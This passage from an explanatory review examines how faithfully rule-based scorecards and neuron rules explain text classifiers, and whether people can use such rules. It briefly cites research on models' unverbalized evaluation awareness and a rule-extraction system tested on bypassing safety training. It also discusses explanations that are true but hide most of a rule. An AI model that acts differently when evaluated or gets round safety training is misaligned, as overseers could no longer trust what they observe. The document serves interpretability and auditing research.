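A single variable is nearly enough for spam but almost useless for sarcasm, where always giving the most common label would agree with the classifier 54.8% of the time. Using 64 variables raises fidelity on sarcasm to 82.8% but makes the scorecard four times as long. The Boolean formulas are shorter and average 86.0% fidelity. Gao and colleagues also tried five other language models on four of the tasks, with broadly similar results. Results were much worse on a three-class hate speech task, where the scorecard agreed with the classifier on only 66.0% of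 texts and the literal words did almost as well at 65.3%.

J-Miner has an advantage over literal words because the network's earlier processing lets one variable, like a concept, cover many different wordings. On average, a variable's name occurs in the text in only 9.8% of its activations, and scorecards that ignored those cases did just as well, at 88.6%. The scorecard therefore shows how the variables combine but not why the network activated "worse" for a particular text, which may be the harder part of the decision.

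### The decisions that differ

A fidelity of 88.8% means that the rules and the classifier disagree on about one text in nine, and they disagree more often when the classifier is wrong. The classifier mislabeled 281 of the 3,300 test texts, and the scorecards repeated 186 of those errors, or 66.2%. The published figures imply that the scorecards disagree with the classifier on 10% of the texts it labels correctly and 34% of those it gets wrong.

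This is a serious limitation for an auditor. In about a third of the cases where the classifier wrongly flags a harmless comment, the scorecard doesn't flag it and so doesn't explain the error. The literal-word rules are worse, repeating only 50.9% of the errors.

Repeating an error also does not prove that the rules have captured its cause. When Gao and colleagues kept the 16 variables but refitted the weights to the true labels, the scorecards still repeated 63.7% of the errors, only seven fewer errors than before. The shared errors must therefore come mostly from the variables, and hardly at all from weights that learned the classifier's particular mistakes. Some of the texts may be so misleading that almost any classifier would get them wrong.

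### Running the rules without the classifier

J-Miner has to run the classifier to determine which variables are active. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues trained a separate network with about 33 million weights to predict the variables from the text. The original scorecard then converts these predictions into a label. These labels matched the classifier's 91.1% of the time, more often than the labels the scorecard produced from the real variables. A second version of the network, also trained on the classifier's output probabilities, raised agreement to 93.3%.

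But the readers reproduced the variables poorly. The first got all 16 right on only 18.4% of texts, and the second on 17.1%. In the Twilight example, the first reader missed "amazing" and switched on seven more negative variables, which moved the score from −2.255 to −8.782. When the readers changed a score, the first moved it towards the classifier's label 86% of the time, and the second 91%. They seem to have learned to predict the label and then set the variables to match, much as a dominant selector picks words to fit a decision it has already made. An operator who used such a reader could follow the arithmetic from variables to label, but the variables might not be the ones active in the classifier.

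Gao and colleagues also trained the same small network to imitate the classifier directly, without variables or rules, and its fidelity was 92.8%. This opaque network had no access to the classifier's activations, yet it agreed with the classifier more often than the rules built from those activations did. High fidelity is useful in a substitute for the classifier, but it is weak evidence about how the classifier works.

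### Rules over single neurons

NeuroLogic, the system that Geng and colleagues used to extract rules from a classifier of emotions in tweets, builds its atoms from single neurons instead of words. For each neuron and class, it looks for the activation threshold t that best separates that class from the others. It scores each threshold by its purity:

> purity = share of the class's texts with activation of at least t + share of other texts with activation below t

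A perfect threshold has a purity of 2, and one that every text reaches has a purity of 1. If 90% of sad tweets reach the threshold and 85% of other tweets do not, the purity is 1.75. The average purity of the selected neurons rose from about 1.1 in the network's first layer to 1.8 in its sixth and last.

NeuroLogic keeps the 15 purest neurons for each class and turns each into an atom, such as "neuron 298 reaches its threshold". Each text in the class then has a pattern of true and false atoms, and joining all the patterns with OR gives a DNF rule. With three atoms, for example, the sad tweets might show only two patterns:

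> IF (A AND B AND C) OR (A AND B AND NOT C), THEN sadness.

Here C makes no difference, so the rule could be just "A AND B". In practice, a decision tree removes atoms that contribute little. For the last layer, this left 114 ANDs across the four emotions, averaging four to six atoms each.

These rules reached an accuracy of 80.58%, almost equal to the network's 80.59%, while rules from the first layer reached only 38.92%. Geng and colleagues report fidelity of 90% to 93% on four small non-text datasets, but give no fidelity for the tweets. They also seem to have chosen the neurons using the dataset's labels instead of the network's predictions. If so, the rules show how well the activations predict the true emotion, which is not quite the same as how the network decides.

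An atom about neuron 298 means nothing to a reader, so NeuroLogic links the atoms to words. It masks one word of a tweet at a time. If masking a word changes an atom from true to false, NeuroLogic links the atom to that word and its rough position, such as "sad" near the end. In the last layer, the words linked to sadness are mostly sensible and include "lost", "depression" and "nightmare". Those linked to optimism include "not" and "user", which an auditor might want to investigate. Some links have very little support, such as the one between "today" and a neuron for joy in the fifth layer, which comes from a single tweet.

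The rules also lose much of their accuracy when words replace neurons. The word rules detected sadness with an F1 of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for EmoLex, a published dictionary of emotion words. The original network's F1 was probably much higher, since a classifier that is right on 80% of tweets would normally score above 0.499 on one of four emotions. Only the neuron rules match the network's accuracy, and people can't interpret them without the links from neurons to words.

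### Names and absences

J-Miner's variables already have names, but the names can mislead. The variable "hate" stands for a type of activation that tends to make the model produce that word, which may not match what a person means by hate. In one toxic comment, the lens found "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless". Some of the evidence is located at tokens without letters or digits, mostly punctuation. When Gao and colleagues ignored these tokens, fidelity on toxic comments fell from 90.5% to 84.7%.

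NOT needs even more care to interpret. In a J-Miner rule, "NOT worse" holds whenever "worse" is not among the three highest-scoring words at any token in the layers that J-Miner reads, even if it ranks fourth at every token. The text may still contain the word, and the writer may still have an unfavourable opinion.

The choice of words can also determine whether the lens detects anything. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an attempt to predict from the lens whether a model would produce a certain marker. With a word list from Anthropic, the median area under the ROC curve across four benchmarks was 0.531, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A longer list raised it to 0.717. An auditor who tried only the first list might have concluded that the activations contained no usable evidence.

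J-Miner can also use the logit lens or a sparse autoencoder in place of the Jacobian lens. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns many patterns and rebuilds each activation by combining a few of them. These patterns, often called features, have no names until someone examines the texts that activate them. Gao and colleagues tested all three methods on four tasks, and average fidelity was 89.9% with the Jacobian lens, 90.8% with the logit lens and 91.7% with sparse autoencoders. The main benefit of the Jacobian lens was readability. Of its 64 variables, 63 were complete English words, compared with 24 for the logit lens, whose other variables were in other scripts or were fragments such as "lessly".

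### From agreement to cause

Fidelity, the comparison on the 281 errors and the results of the text readers all measure agreement. To learn what causes a decision, one has to change something and see whether the decision changes.

Gao and colleagues did this by deleting words. For each suitable text, they took the active variable that contributed most to the score and deleted the words where the lens had found it. If the variable counted towards "toxic", the classifier's own score should then move towards "not toxic". The score moved in the predicted direction 61% of the time on average across the six tasks, compared with 48% when they deleted the same number of random words. In the comment with "dark" and "shameless", deleting those two words changed the classifier's label to "not toxic", while deleting "won" and "best" did not.

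The lens therefore helps locate words that matter, although the prediction was wrong in about four cases out of ten. The test does not show that the activation called "hate" matters, because deleting words changes many activations at once. In this example, three other variables also became inactive. Similarly, NeuroLogic's masking test shows that a word affects a neuron, but not that the neuron affects the label.

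A more direct test changes the activation and leaves the text alone. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that this is necessary because an activation pattern might record what the model is doing without affecting it, as a scoreboard records a game. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" before the model answered. When they replaced the activation pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby", so in this task the pattern affected the answer.

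Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens patterns at each token in a range of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. Multi-step reasoning collapsed, but the model classified sentiment about as well as before. The strongest lens words therefore seem largely unnecessary for classifying sentiment in that model, even if they would predict the label well. The same may be true of J-Miner's variables, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a general-purpose model, and a small model trained only to classify might work differently.

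One result from Gao and colleagues suggests that the variables do more than repeat the final label. On three tasks, rules from a single middle layer came within two points of the full version. In that layer, the label read directly at the end of the prompt agreed with the classifier's final decision only 55% to 60% of the time. The evidence was therefore available before the final decision had formed at the end of the prompt, although the network may not have used it. One could test whether it did by removing the pattern for "worse" from the activations and checking whether the label changes, but Gao and colleagues did not try this.

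In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) run tests of this kind on features from sparse autoencoders. First, they replace an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and count how often the label stays the same, to check whether the features together retain enough information for the decision. Then they switch off one feature at a time and measure how much the prediction changes. An average over all texts can hide the effect of a rare feature. If a feature is active in 2% of texts, and switching it off changes the label in half of those, only 1% of all labels change. They therefore also report the effect on just the texts where the feature is active.

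Their method, ClassifSAE, found more clearly defined concepts than the methods they compared it with, but it came second on how strongly the concepts affected predictions. They conclude that there is a tradeoff between clarity and influence. An auditor who prefers concepts that are easy to name may therefore miss some that have more influence on the label.

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) introduces MechaRule, a system that finds neurons whose suppression changes a model's behaviour and produces rules that predict on which inputs this will happen. Researchers can test a rule's causal claim by suppressing the neurons on new inputs. Sovrano et al. tested MechaRule on arithmetic and on attempts to bypass a model's safety training, but not on text classification.

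## Whether people can predict, check and correct rule-based classifiers

Suppressing a neuron can reveal whether a rule reflects what a classifier does, but whether a person can use the rule depends on the task. For example, most readers will find the rule "if a message contains *refund*, it is a complaint" plausible, because people who want refunds are often unhappy. To predict the classifier's next decision, they have to apply the rule to a new message, such as "Where can I read your refund policy?" To notice that the resulting label is wrong, they also have to recognise that the message isn't a complaint. To repair the classifier, they have to find a change that corrects this label without making others wrong.

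Someone can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the next. A plausible rule may apply to so few texts that it hardly helps readers predict how the classifier will label the rest. Readers who predict every decision correctly may still miss mistakes, because spotting one requires judging the text independently, and readers who trust the rule may not do so. Even if they spot a mistake, they may not know which rule to change, or may replace it with a worse one.

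The user studies described so far gave people different tasks. Readers judged how plausible SELOR's reasons were, respondents in the LENp survey had to spot a misleading word, and four data scientists repaired RuleNN's rules.

### Predicting the next decision

Ribeiro and colleagues tested with 26 students, who had some training in machine learning, whether Anchor's rules help people predict what a model will do. In two of the four tasks, the models used tables of personal details to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year or whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. The other two tasks used a system that answers questions about a photograph, so none of the four was text classification.

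The students first looked at examples of a model's predictions and tried to predict its output for new cases. They then saw one explanation, from either LIME or Anchor, and tried again. The researchers asked them to answer only when they were very confident and to choose "I don't know" otherwise. The table shows the percentage of cases they answered and the percentage of those answers that were right.

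| Task | Answered: no explanation | LIME | Anchor | Right: no explanation | LIME | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79.6 | 89.2 | 43.1 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 100.0 |
| Arrest | 63.5 | 55.4 | 24.6 | 83.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| Photograph 1 | 39.8 | 71.5 | 31.9 | 61.5 | 57.5 | 93.0 |
| Photograph 2 | 30.8 | 54.2 | 27.3 | 68.4 | 76.3 | 98.9 |

With an anchor, the students answered faster and were nearly always right when they answered, but they answered much less often. On income, they answered about 61% of all cases correctly with LIME and 43% with Anchor, but they also answered about 28% wrongly with LIME and none wrongly with Anchor. The students seem mainly to have learned from the anchors when not to guess. With a second explanation, Anchor lost its lead on income, where 87.4% of answers were right compared with 89.9% for LIME. On arrests, where the two had been level, LIME fell to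 72.9% and Anchor reached 95.8%.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, criticise this design. If people may skip cases, the test favours rules that rarely apply. And if a model is usually right, people can predict its output by working out the correct answer themselves, without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal therefore required an answer for every case and chose cases so that the model was right on half of them.

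Participants predicted the labels of two models, one that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted income from a table. They were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 answers across 39 tests. In one kind of test, they studied 16 examples, predicted the model's labels for new inputs, studied the same examples with explanations, and predicted again. In the other, they saw an input with the model's label and predicted the label of an altered version, first without an explanation of the original label and then with one.

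Before seeing explanations, participants predicted 62.7% of the film-review labels correctly. Anchor's rules raised this by 1.7 percentage points and LIME's weights by 1.0, each with a margin of error of more than nine points. The true effect on text could therefore be a useful gain or a moderate loss. On the income task, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points from 70.7%, which was statistically significant, while Anchor's gain of 5.0 points was not.

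An anchor may be of little use here because it gives a condition that is enough for a label, and so provides no information about a sentence that fails the condition. In one example, the model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered sentence replaced that word with "teary" and made two other changes, and the model labelled it negative. After the students had seen an explanation of any kind, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were right.

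The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Knowing when a rule does not apply helps an auditor who can set doubtful cases aside, but it can't improve the score of someone who has to answer every question.

Hase and Bansal also asked the students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation revealed the model's reasons. On text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in the students' accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so they found no evidence that people do better with explanations they rate highly. This is a reason to be cautious about studies in which people only judge whether an explanation looks good.

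### Length, layout and unfamiliar terms

When the rules themselves are the classifier, a person can predict a label by applying them, so how the rules are arranged matters. A decision set contains if-then rules that each apply independently, like the combinations in a DNF rule. A decision list joins its rules with "else if", so each rule applies only if no earlier rule does.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, cite an experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) that compared decision sets with decision lists. In it, 47 students on a data mining course were given rules that diagnosed diseases from a table of patients' details. When asked to describe the patients with a given disease, students with the decision set were right 81% of the time and students with the decision list 17%. On true-or-false questions, the figures were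 97% and 82%. Students with the list often forgot that a rule applies only if all the earlier rules don't. Different learning algorithms produced the set and the list, so their content differed as well as their layout, but a gap of 64 points is hard to attribute to content alone.

Even a reader who applies a rule correctly may misjudge which parts of it matter. *No silver bullet* gives a decision list over five atoms. When all five are true, the label comes from a rule that requires all five. But the first two being true is enough to fix the label, because other rules give the same label whenever one of the remaining three is false. A reader who saw only that rule would expect a change in the fifth atom to change the label.

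Lage and colleagues measured what makes a decision set slow to use. They recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed practice questions and didn't take unusually long over any answer. They invented rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants worked out what the rules recommended, checked a given recommendation, or judged whether changing one fact would affect it.

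People slowed down most when the rules introduced new terms, each defined once as a combination of conditions that several rules could then use. Each new term added about six seconds to an answer, while each extra rule added about one second. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no clear effect. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination each time instead of naming it, which surprised the researchers.

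None of this had a significant effect on accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. People in a hurry may behave differently. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which compares decision-tree rules with weighted factors, models users as choosing the way of reasoning that best balances speed and accuracy. If that model is realistic, a moderator with hundreds of messages to check may stop applying slow rules in full.

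The finding about new terms is relevant to text classifiers that use dictionaries or named concepts. A concept such as "rude service" shortens a rule, and it probably takes readers less time than an invented term about aliens because the phrase is familiar.

People do not necessarily find shorter rules more plausible. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models* (Fürnkranz et al., 2020) used about 3,000 crowdsourced judgements and found no strong preference for simple rules and a weak preference for longer ones in some domains. The paper relates this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of two things to be more likely than one of them alone. Adding conditions to a rule can therefore make it more convincing, even though the rule then takes longer to apply.

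The acceptable number of rules also depends on the reader's job. For *Model Requirements for Explainable AI*, Heider et al. interviewed staff at a plastics manufacturer about a planned system to help operators adjust their machines. Interviewees generally preferred simpler models. But one manager expected that operators would want less explanation as the system became more autonomous, while process engineers would always want detailed explanations. Heider et al. suggest that someone who has to understand a single decision may need only the rules that matched it. This evidence comes from interviews at one company, not a controlled test, and Heider et al. warn that the findings may not apply elsewhere.

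### Noticing that a decision is wrong

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence against transparency. In a series of preregistered experiments, 3,800 participants used models that estimated housing prices from tabular data. The models gave identical predictions but differed in the number of inputs and in whether people could see how they worked. People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when doing so would have helped them. People who could see inside a model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think was probably due to information overload.

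Rules may also persuade people to rely more on a model's predictions, even when these are wrong. User studies have found that both rules and examples often have this effect, according to the review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025). A smaller experiment, *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), asked people to make four decisions about business processes before and after seeing an explanation. The results fit this pattern in the high-accuracy group, where people who saw rules averaged 2.27 correct decisions before and 2.23 after, while their average confidence rose from 3.88 to 4.07. However, these changes are well within the variation between people, and in the low-accuracy group correct decisions rose slightly, from 2.39 to 2.52.

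Most recent evidence on text concerns explanations that are not rules. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 2,452 volunteers judged whether AI had written each text they saw, with a language model's explanation beside it. They were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing, and mistook most of the AI-written texts for human work. This figure alone doesn't establish whether the explanations made them more or less accurate.

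These disappointing results may arise partly because some tasks leave explanations little to add. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimates how much a person could gain from an explanation beyond what is already available without it, and applies this to two earlier experiments on text. For sentiment, nearly all the explanations could add almost nothing to people's own judgement, so the method would have predicted that they wouldn't help. For detecting deceptive texts, there was moderate room for improvement. The argument is convincing, since most people can tell whether a review is favourable by reading it. It would justify testing rules on harder material, such as contracts or long policies. But it doesn't explain why seeing inside a model made people worse at catching its errors.

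If overload is the cause, the obvious remedy is to show less, for example only the rule that decided the case.

### Making a correction that works

People who can predict a model's decisions may not be able to name the rule behind them, which they need to know before they can change it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants learned to predict a model whose decisions depended on peaks or troughs in a curve. Of those who predicted at least 80% of its decisions correctly, only about half could name the rule. The rest described something else or nothing. When the explanations were entirely correct, 14 participants identified the rule, compared with 17 when they were 85% correct, 4 when they were 70% correct and 2 when they were 55% correct.

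Asking people to correct a classifier also affects their opinion of it, and this effect is easy to confuse with an improvement in the classifier. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) used a simple classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. One group corrected its labels, another corrected the five words given as reasons for its labels, and a third gave no feedback. After each round, a 45-second pause made it look as though the classifier was learning from the feedback. This experiment can measure trust and perceived accuracy, but not whether people's corrections would have improved the classifier.

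Being able to edit a rule easily is useful only if the rule still decides the labels. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* presents a rulebook in the form of a decision set written in ordinary sentences, so that a person can audit or edit one rule without rechecking the others. But the finished classifier is a small language model that learned from reasoning based on the rulebook and was then trained further to improve on it. It classifies without the rulebook, so an edit has no effect until someone retrains the model. Edits would take effect at once if the rulebook were in the prompt, but for predicting whether patients will return to hospital, that approach had an F1 averaged over the classes of 0.597, compared with 0.652 for the finished classifier.

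### A true reason that hides most of the rule

Showing only the rule that decided a case spares the reader a long list, but it also lets a classifier's owner choose how much to reveal. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) uses this in a method called Faithful Defense, intended to let companies give honest reasons without making their models easy to copy.

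Zhong and colleagues start with a classifier that is itself a decision set. They define an explanation as faithful if it contains all the conditions of some rule that the case satisfies, even if it adds other conditions that the case also meets. For example, if a lender refuses everyone with an income below $5,000, the lender can tell a refused 19-year-old that the reason was "income below $5,000 and age 20 or less". This is true, since the lender refuses everyone who fits that description. Zhong and colleagues also point out that the lender could have split its rule into one for people up to 20 and one for older people without changing any decisions, and the explanation would then be a complete rule.

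Faithful Defense picks the extra conditions that leave the fewest training cases covered, up to a set length. Anchor does the reverse and looks for the broadest rule that holds. Both could return true statements about the same decision, but Anchor's would reveal as much as possible about the model and Faithful Defense's as little as possible.

Suppose a moderation system uses the crude rule "if a post contains *immigrant*, remove it". Someone whose post also contained "vermin" could receive the explanation "*immigrant* AND *vermin*". This correctly predicts that other posts with both words will be removed, but the extra condition makes the rule seem sensible and hides the fact that the system also removes "My grandmother was an immigrant". It would also mislead a user who rewrote the post without "vermin" and expected it to stay up. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that there may be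 other reasons for the decision, but users couldn't tell from that notice that some of the stated conditions were unnecessary.

They tested the method on three tables of credit data, with simulated attackers and no human participants. Each attacker could submit 2,000 made-up applications and use the answers to build a copy of the model. In some tests, the attackers learned hardly more from the explanations than they would have from the decisions alone. None of the explanations covered a case the model would have decided differently. When the researchers used LIME's explanations as rules in the same way, these wrongly covered 3.3% to 19.8% of such cases.

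Zhong and colleagues argue that without this protection, companies may keep using opaque models with unfaithful explanations. Applicants can still check the facts in a narrowed reason and appeal. This is a fair defence if applicants would otherwise get no true reason. For an auditor, however, a collection of such reasons is a poor substitute for the rules. An auditor who can't see the rules could resubmit the same text several times, each time removing one stated condition, to see which conditions the label depends on. Rules can also be too narrow when nobody intends to hide anything, as SELOR's often are.

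### Word lists that change when the decisions do not

A narrowed rule is at least true of the model, whereas the lists of important words that often accompany purely neural classifiers may not be. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tested four common ways of ranking words by importance. For BERT and three similar networks, they trained pairs of classifiers on the same data with the same settings. The two classifiers in each pair differed only in the random starting weights of the layers added on top of the pretrained network, and they gave the same label to the vast majority of texts.

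For texts to which both classifiers gave the same label, the researchers listed the most important quarter of the words for each classifier. They measured overlap by dividing the number of words on both lists by the number on either. If each list has eight words and six are on both, the overlap is six out of ten, or 60%. The average overlap was between 56% and 68%, depending on the ranking method. Two people could therefore submit the same review to two nearly identical classifiers and get the same label, but find that about a quarter of the words given as reasons differed.

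Zafar and colleagues then replaced the added layers of one classifier with random ones, which made its labels meaningless. For two of the four methods, the randomized classifier's word lists overlapped with the working classifier's about as much as the lists of the two working classifiers had with each other (69% compared with 68%, and 64% compared with 67%). The overlap was clearly lower only for SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution by hiding different combinations of words (29% compared with 65%). Some overlap was expected because the randomized classifier kept the working classifier's lower layers. Even so, a word list that looks much the same for a working classifier and a broken one is weak evidence about how either reaches its decisions.

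Two networks' lists of important words can differ and both be correct. A favourable review may contain "superb", "moving" and "funny", any one of which would be enough for a positive label, and the two networks may rely on different ones. Zafar and colleagues mention this redundancy as a possible cause of the differences. But a reader cannot tell from the lists alone whether the networks differ or the ranking method is faulty.

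Retraining can change learned rules for the same reason, since "refund" and "money back" may be equally good evidence of a complaint. SELOR gave a different rule for more than a quarter of reviews after retraining. But if the rules are the whole classifier, changing a rule changes how it decides. An operator can compare the old and new rules line by line, run both versions on the same messages, and read the messages whose labels changed.
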